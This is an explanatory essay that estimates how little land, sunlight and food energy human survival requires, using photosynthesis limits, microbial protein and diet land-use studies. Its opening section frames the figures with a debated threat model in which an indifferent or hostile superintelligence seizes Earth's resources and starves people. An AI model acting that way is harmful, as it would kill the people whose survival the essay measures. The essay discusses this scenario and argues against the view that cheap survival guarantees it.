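# How small a share of Earth's land, sunlight and matter human survival requires

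## The question and the quantities it rests on

Humans need very little of Earth's land, sunlight and matter to survive, and almost none of the Sun's energy output. The bodies of all living people together use less than a tenth as much power as human industry.

People debating superintelligence argue over how little humans need to survive. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person, and than humanity working together, at nearly every intellectual task. The term has no exact threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes it as "way smarter than humans and humanity".

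One side of the debate holds that a superintelligence would leave people what they need because they need so little. Its proponents argue that the Solar System contains vastly more matter and energy than Earth does, so a superintelligence would have no use for the planet and would build elsewhere. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a critic of this view, attributes it to the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The other side's reply, "That something would be cheap does not mean it will get done", appears in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

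The critics accept that keeping humans alive would take little power. They count about 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people, and Yudkowsky notes that this is a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth, let alone of the Sun's total output. The arithmetic shows how much power humans need, but whether an AI would leave them that much depends on the AI's goals.

Much of the argument concerns an indifferent AI, whose goals give no value, positive or negative, to whether humans live. A hostile AI would count human deaths as a gain and might use resources to bring them about. An indifferent AI would use none for that purpose, but it could still starve people by building over their farmland, or feed them for as long as it found them useful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to take the resources humans need to survive, even if these are a small share of the total. An AI with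 slight concern, whose goals give a small positive weight to humans staying alive, is a separate case. The size of the share matters most here, since a weak preference is more likely to prevail when satisfying it takes few resources.

### Four totals

"A small share" has no meaning unless the total is stated. For example, farms and pastures cover 48 million square kilometres, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). That is 44 percent of the land free of ice and desert, 32 percent of all land, and 9 percent of the planet's surface. Below, a share is the part of a stated total that human survival uses, and most of the shares refer to one of four totals.

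The smallest of these quantities is Earth's land, about 149 million square kilometres, or 29 percent of the planet's surface. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) classes 104 million of those as habitable, 28 million as barren and 15 million as glacier. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) leaves out Antarctica and counts 130 million square kilometres, or 135 million with inland waters. A percentage of "world land" from an agricultural source is therefore usually somewhat higher than the same area divided by 149 million.

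Earth intercepts sunlight at a rate of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or joules per second. In one hour, that amounts to about 173,000 terawatt-hours, more than the roughly 160,000 terawatt-hours that humanity consumed in all of 2017 (Explaining Science, 2019). This is the total at the top of the atmosphere, and crops can use only the light that reaches the ground. According to The Open University, the atmosphere and surface together absorb about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ watts, of which the surface absorbs 0.8 × 10¹⁷. Most of the sunlight they don't absorb is reflected back to space.

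The Sun's whole output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Nearly all of it passes the planets and leaves the Solar System.

The last total is the affectable universe, a term the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) for the region that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could ever reach. In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are permanently out of reach. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, a few fewer each year, and Ord estimates their combined starlight at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. He arranges the totals on an extended version of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they could harness. Power increases by a factor of about a billion from a planet's sunlight to a star's output, a further 100 billion from one star to the Milky Way, and another billion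 from the Milky Way to the affectable universe.

For water, air and minerals the natural total is Earth's own stock of each.

### Earth's fraction of the Sun's output

The number that comes up most often in the dispute is the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, which follows by geometry from Earth's radius and its distance from the Sun. A resolution of the International Astronomical Union, IAU (2015), gave Earth's equatorial radius R as 6.378 × 10⁶ metres. An earlier resolution fixed the astronomical unit, in effect Earth's average distance d from the Sun, at 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres.

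The Sun shines about equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance d, it has spread over an imaginary sphere with the Sun at the centre and an area of

4πd² = 2.81 × 10²³ square metres.

Earth sits on that sphere and blocks the light that would have passed through a flat disc of its own radius. The disc is the right shape to use, and not the curved half of the globe that faces the Sun, because a ball casts a circular shadow. Its area is

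πR² = 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres.

Dividing the disc by the sphere cancels π and leaves

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (2.13 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same ratio, although the percentage printed beside it is too large by a factor of 100; the correct one is 0.000000045 percent. Earth's orbit is slightly elliptical, so the fraction rises and falls by about 3 percent over the year.

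At Earth's distance, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. Multiplying this by the area of Earth's disc gives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. Taking 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts gives the same answer, within rounding. This agreement does not independently confirm the figure, because astronomers calculate the Sun's output by multiplying the measured 1,361 watts per square metre by the area of the sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance.

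Insolation, the sunlight arriving on a surface, averages far less than 1,361 watts per square metre across the Earth. NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight* explains that half the planet is always dark, and that light arrives at a slant and spreads over more ground everywhere except directly under the Sun. The globe's surface has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, so the average over day, night and all latitudes is a quarter of 1,361, or 340 watts per square metre, before clouds and air reflect or absorb some of it.

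### The body as a 100-watt load

A living body turns food into heat at a fairly steady rate, usually rounded to 100 watts for a person at rest. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.64 million joules, or 2,065 kilocalories.

A hundred watts is a little more than a body uses at complete rest. FAO defines the basal metabolic rate as "the minimal rate of energy expenditure compatible with life". Physiologists measure it in a person lying awake and still at a comfortable temperature, ten to twelve hours after the last meal. The standard prediction equations put it at about 80 watts for a middle-aged man of 70 kilograms and 65 watts for a woman of 60 kilograms. Nobody can live on that for long, because digesting food adds about a tenth to the basal rate and every movement adds more. The basal rate makes up 45 to 70 percent of a person's daily energy use, depending on age and way of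 life. A hundred watts is thus a fair average for adults who rest for much of the day and are only lightly active otherwise.

The world has about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, citing United Nations projections. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates 8.2 billion for the same month and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. The difference between the two current figures is too small to affect anything below, but the projected peak would raise every requirement by a little over a quarter.

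At 100 watts each, 8.3 billion people need 830 gigawatts. A million people need 100 megawatts, which is within the output of a single small power station. The table gives each of the four totals per person alive, so that the last three rows can be compared directly with the 100 watts.

| Total | Size | Size per person alive |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's land | 149 million km² | 1.8 hectares |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 21 million W |
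| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ W |
| Starlight of the affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | 5 × 10³⁶ W |

The 830 gigawatts come to about one part in 210,000 of the sunlight Earth intercepts, and one part in 460 trillion of the Sun's output. Both fractions are lower bounds because they include only the energy that bodies release. People get that energy from plants, or from animals that ate plants. A crop stores only a small part of the sunlight that falls on it, so growing food takes many times more energy in sunlight than the food contains.

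Keeping the whole planet lit as it is now, with its oceans, forests and weather, takes one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The power in human bodies alone equals one part in 460 trillion. These two shares are easy to confuse, but the first is about 210,000 times the second, and an argument that begins with one cannot simply switch to the other. An AI that kept people alive with as few resources as it could might well leave the forests without sunlight.

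### Three standards of living

What humans need also depends on how well they are to live. Bare survival requires only enough food, water, air and warmth for people to stay alive and raise the next generation. A decent life adds good health, proper housing, medicine, schooling and some freedom to do things that survival does not require. Present consumption is what humanity uses now, including what it wastes, and is very unequally distributed.

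For food, UN agencies have turned all three into numbers. The nearest official measure to bare survival is the minimum dietary energy requirement. Our World in Data's *Minimum dietary energy requirement* (2026) reproduces FAO's definition of it as the least energy that keeps a person of a given age and sex at the lowest acceptable weight for their height, with low physical activity. FAO statisticians average it over the age and sex groups of a population. For a decent life, the corresponding measure is FAO's energy requirement, the intake that maintains body size and a desirable level of activity "consistent with long-term good health". It includes the extra energy that children need for growth and that women need in pregnancy and while breastfeeding. People can get by on less for a time, and some of the body's adjustments to scarcity improve the odds of surviving it, but they also bring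 slower growth in children, loss of muscle, more disease, and hours of forced rest.

The present world average food supply, in calories, is less than one and a half times the round figure for bare survival. FAO's *Annex II Definitions of indicators* gives 2,330 kilocalories a day, or 113 watts, as the reference intake behind UN estimates of the cost of a healthy diet. The average supply in 2019–2021 was 2,960 kilocalories per person per day, or 143 watts, according to FAO figures reported in The Brussels Times' *3,540 calories*. This figure includes food that households throw away.

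Counting only calories understates the difference between surviving and living decently, though. A diet can supply enough energy and still lack protein, vitamins or minerals, and foods rich in these cost more. In 2024 about 2.60 billion people could not afford a healthy diet, according to Vikaspedia, an information portal of the Indian government. Most of them still survived and raised children.

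Present consumption exceeds subsistence by much more in total energy use than in food. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power, while the consumption figure for 2017 works out to 18 trillion. Spread over today's population, that is between 1,400 and 2,200 watts per person, or about 14 to 22 times the power the body itself uses. Most of it goes to heating, transport, industry and electricity. Humanity also uses more land than subsistence requires. The farmland total for 2023 in FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) comes to nearly 0.6 hectares per person, of which only 0.19 is cropland.

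A promise to "leave humans their share" could therefore mean quite different amounts, and the people who make the argument seldom say which. The figures below are for bare survival unless labeled otherwise.

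## Sunlight needed to make food

The bodies of 8.3 billion people use 830 gigawatts, or 0.83 terawatts. The sunlight needed to feed them equals that power divided by the efficiency with which sunlight becomes food. At 1 percent efficiency, for example, it is 83 terawatts.

Efficiencies vary almost a hundredfold, from about 0.05 percent for present farming to 4.6 percent for the theoretical limit of a plant such as wheat. The estimate of sunlight needed therefore depends far more on the efficiency chosen than on any uncertainty about population or how much people eat.

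### Losses inside the leaf

Photosynthetic efficiency is the fraction of the sunlight falling on a crop that the plant stores as chemical energy. Zhu, Long and Ort (2008), in *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy*, calculated that it cannot exceed 4.6 percent in C3 plants or 6 percent in C4 plants. The first compound a plant makes from carbon dioxide has three carbon atoms in C3 plants, such as wheat, rice, soybeans and potatoes, and four in C4 plants, such as maize, sugar cane and sorghum.

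The three plant scientists traced the losses in more detail in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (2010). Of every 100 units of energy in sunlight, this much remains after each step:

| Step | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| Light of usable wavelengths | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Light the leaf absorbs | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Energy delivered to the reaction centres | 37.2 | 37.2 |
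| Energy stored in carbohydrate | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Left after photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Left after respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Plants can use light with wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, and more than half of the Sun's energy arrives outside that band, much of it as infrared. Leaves also reflect or let through about a tenth of the usable light, mostly green. A blue photon carries 75 percent more energy than a red one, but the reaction centres, where the chemistry begins, can use only as much energy as a red photon has, and the excess turns into heat.

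The largest loss after that occurs when the plant makes carbohydrate. Thermodynamics allows at most 63 percent of a red photon's energy to do chemical work. A C3 plant needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into carbohydrate. Eight moles of red photons supply 874 kilojoules of usable energy, and the carbohydrate they produce contains 477 kilojoules.

C3 plants then lose about half of what they have stored to photorespiration. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, sometimes captures oxygen instead, and the plant uses energy to deal with the result. This raises the minimum from 8 photons per molecule of carbon dioxide to 13 at 25 °C. C4 plants largely avoid photorespiration by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme, which takes four extra photons per molecule. The 2008 limits apply at 30 °C and 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The advantage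 of C4 plants shrinks as the concentration rises, disappearing near 700 parts per million.

Finally, plants respire, burning some of their own carbohydrate to grow and maintain their cells. Zhu and colleagues assumed that respiration uses 30 percent of the carbon a plant fixes, the low end of the 30 to 60 percent range for major crops. The limits of 4.6 and 6 percent are therefore optimistic even for a healthy plant.

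### From the leaf to the harvest

With few exceptions, the best efficiencies in the field are about a third of the theoretical maximums. The main reason is that leaves use bright sunlight inefficiently. A leaf uses more than 80 percent of the usable photons it absorbs in dim light but less than 10 percent in full sun. Its rate of photosynthesis begins to level off at about a quarter of full sunlight. A crop does better than a single flat leaf because its angled upper leaves shade the lower ones and spread the light among them.

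Farmers then harvest only part of the plant. In 2002, researchers in Urbana, Illinois, grew a modern soybean variety under normal farming conditions and measured how much of the light's energy ended up in the seeds. Each square metre of the field received 620 megajoules of usable light over the growing season. The plants intercepted 89 percent of this, stored 3.2 percent of what they intercepted, and put 60 percent of the stored energy into seeds. The seeds from each square metre contained 10.6 megajoules, or about 0.8 percent of the season's full sunlight.

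Annual crops also leave the ground bare or nearly bare for much of the year. Miscanthus, a tall perennial grass related to maize, converts light about as efficiently as maize does, yet it produced 60 percent more plant matter in the American Midwest. Its canopy closed four weeks earlier than that of maize and stayed green until four weeks later. People cannot digest most of the extra growth.

Comparing a harvest with a year of sunlight requires a figure for how much sunlight reaches the ground. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) used a worldwide range of 700 to 2,700 kilowatt-hours per square metre per year, or an average of 80 to 310 watts per square metre. The calculations below use 200 watts, near the middle. At that level, a square metre receives 6,300 megajoules a year, and the energy in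 the Illinois soybean harvest would be 0.17 percent of that.

The average soybean field does worse, delivering 0.07 percent of the year's sunlight as food energy, based on the average yields that Leger and colleagues calculated for nine staple crops in 2017–2019. Farmers worldwide harvest about 2.8 tonnes of soybeans per hectare, compared with 4.6 in the Illinois trial, and the human body extracts less energy from a soybean than burning it would release. By the same calculation, the figure is 0.09 percent for wheat, 0.10 for rice, 0.18 for maize and 0.30 for sugar beet, the highest of the nine.

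Present farming is less efficient than any of these crops. The average person has 0.19 hectares of cropland and a food supply of 143 watts. That is 0.075 watts per square metre, or about 0.04 percent of the sunlight. The figure is low partly because animals eat much of the harvest and return only some of its energy as meat, milk and eggs, and because some cropland grows fuel or fibre. Pastures and fisheries supply part of the 143 watts, so the figure for cropland alone is even lower. Farming now turns roughly 0.05 percent of sunlight into food, and this share could at least double if people ate the crops directly.

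### Food from solar panels and bacteria

People can also turn sunlight into food without growing plants. Some bacteria can live on hydrogen, or on simple chemicals that factories can make with electricity. Their dried mass, a form of single-cell protein, can feed animals and, after processing, people. Leger and colleagues estimated how much sunlight such a system would need if solar farms supplied all its power and machines took its carbon dioxide from the air.

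The chain begins with the solar farm. Under test conditions, solar cells convert about 20 percent of the light that hits them into electricity. Among 628 large solar farms, the median farm converted 4.9 percent of the sunlight falling on its whole site, and the 30th to 70th percentiles ranged from 4.1 to 5.6 percent. The main reason for the difference is that panels cover only about half of the ground, because operators space the rows to keep them from shading each other. Heat, dust and electrical losses lower the output further. Efficiency is also lower at sunnier sites, with the fitted estimate falling from 6.0 percent where yearly sunlight is 1,000 kilowatt-hours per square metre to 3.4 percent where it is 2,500.

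Electricity then has to become something bacteria can consume. Splitting water stores about 70 percent of the electrical energy in hydrogen. Making methanol stores 55 percent, and making formate, a salt of formic acid, stores 40 percent. (A solar panel's 20 percent is not directly comparable with a plant's 4.6 percent for this reason, since a plant's output is already stored chemical energy. Blankenship, Tiede and colleagues therefore compared photosynthesis with panels that drive the splitting of water.)

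The bacteria convert about 32 percent of the energy in hydrogen into biomass, compared with up to 45 percent for methanol and up to 46 percent for formate. Losses at other steps tend to offset the higher percentages, and hydrogen and methanol have nearly the same overall efficiency.

Farm animals can eat the dried bacteria whole. People cannot safely eat large amounts, because bacteria are rich in nucleic acids, which the body breaks down into uric acid. Too much uric acid causes gout. To make human food, the plant operator would break the cells open and keep only the protein, which holds 46 to 63 percent of the energy.

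Another 17 to 36 percent of the electricity goes to capturing carbon dioxide, making ammonia and other nutrients, stirring and cooling the tanks, and drying the product. At the middle of each range for hydrogen, 1,000 joules of sunlight on the site produce 49 joules of electricity. About 32 of those go into splitting water, which yields 23 joules of hydrogen. The bacteria turn this into 7 joules of biomass, and filtering leaves 4 joules of protein.

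The overall efficiency is thus up to 0.8 percent for animal feed and 0.4 percent for human food. At a sunny site receiving 2,000 kilowatt-hours per square metre per year, one hectare would produce about 15 tonnes of protein a year, 13 times the yield of an average soybean field. At 80 grams a day, that is enough protein for more than 500 people, compared with 40 for the soybeans.

The advantage in calories is smaller. Leger and colleagues found that in sunny places the human-food version yields more than twice the calories per hectare of maize, rice or wheat, but only about a third more than sugar beet. The animal-feed version yields more than twice the calories of sugar beet because it keeps the fats and carbohydrates. The same 15 tonnes of protein contain enough energy for only about 80 people at 100 watts each, and nobody can live on protein alone. Other microbes can make fats, but a complete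 diet from tanks would need processes that this estimate doesn't cover.

The estimate also omits the energy needed to build the factories and to make the sorbents, the materials that soak up carbon dioxide from the air. It assumes that recycling the carbon dioxide the tanks give off takes no energy. Counting these energy needs would lower the estimated yield. The yield would also fall if bacteria grew less efficiently in large plants than in the laboratory experiments the estimate relies on. However, the comparison favours soybeans by leaving out the fuel and fertiliser used to grow them, and the solar farm figures come from existing sites, whose owners had little reason to pack panels tightly. Closer rows or more efficient panels would raise the yield per hectare without any change in the biology.

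*Microbial Proteins*, a 2025 review, reports that producing microbial protein takes a tenth to a hundredth as much land as livestock farming. Livestock farming is easier to improve on than crop farming because animals turn only a small part of their feed into food.

### Sunlight for everyone

Dividing 0.83 terawatts by the three efficiencies gives the total sunlight that 8.3 billion people need.

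| Efficiency | Corresponds roughly to | Sunlight needed | Share of sunlight Earth intercepts | Area at 200 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Present farming as a whole | 1,660 TW | 0.95% | 8.3 million km² |
| 0.4% | Bacterial protein from solar power | 208 TW | 0.12% | 1.0 million km² |
| 4.6% | Theoretical limit of a C3 plant | 18 TW | 0.01% | 90,000 km² |

No real crop could match the bottom row, which assumes a plant that works at its theoretical limit all year and has no inedible parts. The middle row is a better guide to what a technically capable caretaker could do with methods people already understand, although the diet has gaps.

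These figures cover only the food needed for bare survival. Producing today's average food supply, including waste, would raise every row by more than 40 percent. The percentages compare sunlight at the ground with sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Earth's surface absorbs a little under half of the sunlight the planet intercepts, so as shares of the sunlight the surface absorbs, the percentages would be about twice as large.

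Feeding everyone by present methods takes about 1 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, or one part in 230 billion of the Sun's output. If 0.05 percent of sunlight is converted into food energy, a million people need 200 gigawatts of sunlight, which falls on about 1,000 square kilometres. At 0.4 percent, they need an eighth as much. These figures exclude the far larger amount of sunlight needed to keep the planet warm enough to live on.

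### How many people photosynthesis could feed

Several researchers have done the reverse calculation, working out how many people the world's sunlight could feed. In *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992), the population biologist Joel Cohen estimated that the world's plants produce 225 billion tonnes of organic matter a year, enough calories for about 1,000 billion people. Feeding that many would require people to eat all of it, including the wood, and leave none for other organisms, even bacteria. By a 1986 estimate that Cohen reports, the 5 billion people then alive and their livestock ate about 3 percent of this growth but took 19 percent in all, counting what they lost or displaced by clearing and converting land.

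The Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit reached a similar ceiling in 1967 by a different method. According to Goff's *Theoretical Limits to Growth* (2025), de Wit divided the world's land into bands of latitude, estimated the potential harvest of each, and calculated that the total could feed 1,022 billion people 2,740 kilocalories a day. In Goff's account, photosynthesis turns a quarter of incoming sunlight into food, which no plant could do. De Wit's population figure implies that about 0.5 percent of the sunlight on land becomes food.

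Space for housing and other uses limited de Wit's population more than food did. When he allowed each person 750 square metres for these uses, the maximum population fell to 146 billion, and at 1,500 square metres it fell to 79 billion. Those numbers are consistent with a food plot of about 125 square metres per person. At that level of productivity, people would need 6 to 12 times as much land for housing and other uses as for growing food.

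Franck, von Bloh and colleagues (2011), in *Harvesting the sun new estimations of the maximum population of planet Earth*, repeated the exercise with a computer model of the world's vegetation. They divided the land into cells half a degree across and calculated the yield of the most productive crop in each. With crops distributed as they were in 2005, the model gave enough calories for 11.4 billion people. Farming all land raised this to 282 billion. Sparing the rainforests and the northern evergreen forests reduced it to 150 billion, and using the land only as pasture reduced it to 96 billion. Applying de Wit's two allowances for living space reduced the 282 billion to 89 billion and 54 billion.

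On these estimates, 8.3 billion people need about 3 percent of the food that land could produce in Franck and colleagues' model, and less than 1 percent of de Wit's total. Both estimates are weak evidence of how many people could live on Earth. Goff notes that the 2011 study left out fresh water, plant nutrients, pests, energy and the transport of food. A calculation with one limiting factor assumes that nothing else runs short first. Shortages also interact. For example, a crop may need irrigation to benefit from fertiliser. Franck and colleagues describe their scenarios as extreme ones in which humankind "may only vegetate on this planet".

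De Wit's next estimate, in *Plant Production* (1968), was more practical. He ruled out the oceans, ice caps, mountains, deserts, most tundra and large parts of the forests, and counted only 18 percent of the land as suitable for farming. A quarter of that area, or 4.5 percent of all land, could supply the calories for 30 billion people if sunlight were the only limit on yields. He assumed that each hectare would feed 50 people on average, after losses of 20 percent. Farmers in his own country were far from such yields, and he blamed the low harvests of poorer countries mainly on a lack of fertiliser and markets.

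Before losses, de Wit's potential harvest comes to 6,250 kilocalories per square metre per year, slightly more than the bacterial protein grown in tanks with power from a solar farm in a sunny place. Crops at their best could therefore match the tanks in calories. The tanks still produce more than today's farming does, and they can also operate in a desert, where de Wit expected no harvest.

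## Land needed to feed people

Farmers use about 4.1 billion hectares, or 28 percent of Earth's land, to produce the world's food. If everyone ate only plants, farmers would need about 1 billion hectares, or 7 percent. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek derived these figures from data on 38,000 farms in 119 countries, and Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021) breaks them down. The figures are for 2010, when the world had about 7 billion people, so a plant-based diet would take about 0.14 hectares per person. At that rate, today's population would need nearly 1.2 billion hectares.

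The 4.1 billion hectares is lower than the 4.8 billion hectares of farmland in the UN's statistics. Poore and Nemecek left out land used for biofuel and other industrial crops, and researchers also disagree about how much lightly grazed rangeland to count as pasture.

Almost three-quarters of the 4.1 billion hectares is pasture. Pasture and the cropland that grows animal feed together make up about 80 percent of the total. A cow produces about 2 kilocalories of beef for every 100 kilocalories of feed. Producing a kilocalorie of beef or lamb takes 50 to 100 times as much land as producing one from plants. People eat 48 percent of the world's cereals directly, while 41 percent goes to animals and 11 percent to industry. A vegan world would therefore need no pasture and less cropland.

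Giving up meat would require different crops. Cereals contain too little of some amino acids, especially lysine, so people would have to eat more beans, peas or soy, not just the grain that animals eat now. They would also need vitamin B12 supplements.

Existing diets that use little land are usually nutritionally poor. Our World in Data's *How much of the world's land would we need* reports Alexander and colleagues' calculation of how much farmland would be needed, at world average yields, if everyone ate a given country's average diet. The American diet would take 138 percent of all habitable land. The diets of Liberia and Mozambique would take 13 percent, or about 9 percent of all land, but these diets lack variety and leave many people short of vitamins and minerals. A better diet can require more land than the present one. In *When too much isn't enough*, KC, Dias and colleagues (2018)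 found that matching world production to nutritional needs would free 51 million hectares of arable land but increase total farmland by 407 million hectares. Replacing animal protein with plant protein saves large amounts of land.

### From a diet to an area

Researchers estimate the land behind a diet by working backwards from what people eat. For each food, the basic calculation is

land = amount eaten × loss factor × processing factor ÷ yield.

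The loss factor covers food that spoils or is thrown away. If a tenth is lost at each of three stages between the farm and the eater, farmers must grow 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37 times what people eat. The processing factor converts a food into the crop it came from. For example, a kilogram of soybeans makes 2.5 kilograms of tofu. With those losses, someone who eats 50 kilograms of tofu a year needs 27 kilograms of soybeans. Growing them takes 98 square metres at the world average yield of 2.8 tonnes per hectare.

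Peters, Picardy and colleagues (2016), in *Carrying Capacity of U.S. agricultural land*, applied this method to ten diets and the farmland of the contiguous United States, using a model that covered 188 foods. *Data Sources, Assumptions, Supporting Calculations, and Structure of the U.S. Foodprint Model* explains the further steps. Meat, milk and eggs require feed for the whole herd or flock, including young cows that do not yet give milk. Some crops, such as soybeans, yield both cooking oil and a protein-rich meal for animals, so adding up the land for each product separately would count the same field twice.

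The last step is to compare the land a diet requires with the land that exists. Peters and colleagues divided it into three classes:

- cultivated cropland, which can grow grain, vegetables and other crops that farmers replant;
- perennial cropland, which they assumed was too steep, wet, rocky or prone to erosion for constant ploughing, and which grows hay and other forage;
- grazing land, which can only feed animals.

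Grazing land yields about 510 kilograms of forage per hectare, compared with 2,240 for cropland used as pasture. Cattle can graze on cropland when the pasture runs out, but farmers cannot grow wheat on a dry hillside. The class of land that runs out first therefore limits how many people a diet can feed. *Foodprint 2.0*, a later version of the model, keeps this rule.

### Why vegans need little land but feed fewer people

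The current American diet required 1.08 hectares per person. Cutting fats and sweeteners to bring its calories to a recommended level lowered this only to 1.03. The other eight diets met the US dietary guidelines and contained progressively less meat, ending with three vegetarian diets that required 0.13 to 0.14 hectares. Of the ten diets, the one that could feed the most people was a vegetarian diet with milk. American farmland could feed 807 million people on that diet and 402 million on the current one, or 2.6 and 1.3 times the US population in 2010.

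The land needed per person fell to an eighth, but the number of people fed only doubled. Much of the land freed by giving up meat is grazing land, which cannot grow crops. Some of it is cropland, however. On the current diet, about 80 percent of the available cropland grows animal feed, according to Tufts Now (2016), the news site of the university where the study began.

The vegan diet fed fewer people than either of the other vegetarian diets, and fewer than two of the healthy diets with meat. It used no grazing or forage land, according to Ensia (2016), an environmental magazine that reported the study in collaboration with the journal. An example with invented numbers shows how using such land can feed more people. Suppose a country has 13 hectares of cultivated cropland and plenty of grass. At 0.13 hectares each, it can feed 100 vegans. If milk from cows on the grass replaces some of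 the crops, each person might need 0.115 hectares of cropland and 0.025 of grass. Each person then uses more land in total, 0.14 hectares, but the 13 hectares of cropland feed 113 people.

The vegan diet's ranking depends on how much hay land farmers could plough. Peters and colleagues assumed that cultivation could not expand beyond its current area, and their results changed considerably when they varied this assumption. The assumption matters less if the goal is to feed a given number of people from as few hectares as possible, because all three vegetarian diets need almost equally little land per person.

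A little milk in the diet can even reduce the total area of land needed. This result comes from a model of the Netherlands that uses linear programming, a method for minimising one quantity while keeping others within set limits. The model assumes that the country neither imports nor exports food or feed, and that everyone gets 2,000 kilocalories and 57 grams of protein a day from five crops (wheat, potatoes, sugar beet, rapeseed and brown beans) and from dairy cows and pigs. The Netherlands has 1.84 million hectares of farmland, of which 12 percent is peat that can grow only grass. For each population size and each share of animal protein from 0 to 80 percent, the model calculates the smallest area that meets everyone's needs.

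The area was smallest when 12 percent of protein came from animals, nearly all of it in milk. Cows can eat straw, beet tops and the pulp left over from making sugar, which people cannot. A vegan population does not turn this material into food, so it has to grow extra crops. Above 12 percent, the leftovers run out and farmers must grow feed. Land use hardly changes between 0 and 20 percent and rises more steeply beyond that. When Peters and colleagues adjusted for crops with two uses, they included the meal from oilseeds but not beet pulp or the by-products of flour milling. This may be one reason why milk had no such advantage in total area in their model.

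The leanest Dutch diets needed 400 to 800 square metres of land per person, or 0.04 to 0.08 hectares. Dutch farms have unusually high yields, and the diets were much plainer than the American ones. The area per person rose with population because the model used fertile clay before sandy soils. At populations of 40 million or more, the diet had to include some animal protein, because feeding everyone required the food that livestock could produce from grass on the peat.

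### Growing a whole diet by hand

Some gardeners claim that people can live from even smaller plots. John Jeavons of Ecology Action, which teaches small-scale food growing, puts the requirement at 4,000 square feet (about 370 square metres) per person. His method relies on hand-dug beds, close planting and compost. The figure appears in Random House's *The Efficacy of the GROW BIOINTENSIVE Method*, an appendix to his gardening handbook. It assumes a vegan diet with plenty of high-calorie root crops, yields in the middle of his range, and a garden that maintains its own soil fertility.

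Jeavons's evidence includes his own wheat harvests. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he began with about 3 pounds of grain per 100 square feet, three-quarters of the US average, and reached 21 pounds after seven years. That is about 10 tonnes per hectare, which is high but not impossible. It shows that a skilled grower can get a high yield from one crop, but a complete diet requires many crops to do well in the same year.

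Independent tests of a complete diet are scarce. A gardener in suburban St. Louis who writes the blog Living Low in the Lou (2013) knew of nobody who had tried one of the published plans, some of which were supposed to supply a full vegan diet from 1,400 square feet or less. Ecology Action's later estimates were larger, at 2,500 to 4,000 square feet or more, because they included space to grow material for compost.

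The gardener then spent eight seasons measuring yields. Living Low in the Lou's *Backyard garden reality revisited, part 1* (2021) gives the results for a garden with 1,200 square feet of beds. The garden produced only a fifth to a third of the calories and protein one adult needs. With the same mix of crops, feeding that adult would have taken about 4,400 square feet. Even this estimate was optimistic, because an animal had eaten that year's popcorn and the gardener substituted the best corn harvest from an earlier year.

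Much of that garden grew berries, flowers and low-calorie vegetables, so the gardener designed another on paper, with a third of the beds in corn, a third in potatoes followed by turnips and bok choy, and the rest in other crops. In a good year, with the best yields obtained for each crop, 2,100 square feet would provide one vegan adult with just enough calories and sufficient protein and calcium. According to Living Low in the Lou's *Backyard gardening reality revisited, part 3* (2021), paths would bring the area to at least 3,000 square feet, and a treeless strip to prevent shade would bring it to 4,000 or 5,000. The work would take 20 to 40 hours a week. The diet would probably contain too little fat, and the gardener doubted that more than a tiny number of people could keep it up.

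These results make Jeavons's figure plausible, but they do not show that a person can live off that much land year after year. The gardener never grew or ate the complete diet. After more than a decade of using Ecology Action's methods, the gardener had also noticed declining yields and more pests and disease, and suspected a mineral imbalance in the soil, according to Resilience's *What I Learned from my Garden in 2014*. The figure also depends on good gardeners, which makes it a poor basis for feeding 8.3 billion people, because skill varies widely. In *What gardens grow*, yields per square foot in Laramie, Wyoming, differed almost tenfold between plots in a single season. *Productivity, resource efficiency and financial savings* reports an even wider spread in South Australia, where the best garden yielded nearly seven times as much as the median.

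### The land ladder

Potatoes need less land than any of the mixed diets. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, studied how Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of 91,800 people, could feed itself if trade collapsed. Lawns, parks and other open ground within the city could feed a fifth of the population. Feeding the rest would take 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside the city, about 155 square metres per person. The potatoes would give each of them 2,080 kilocalories and 81 grams of protein a day, but a diet of potatoes alone would lack fat, vitamin B12 and other nutrients.

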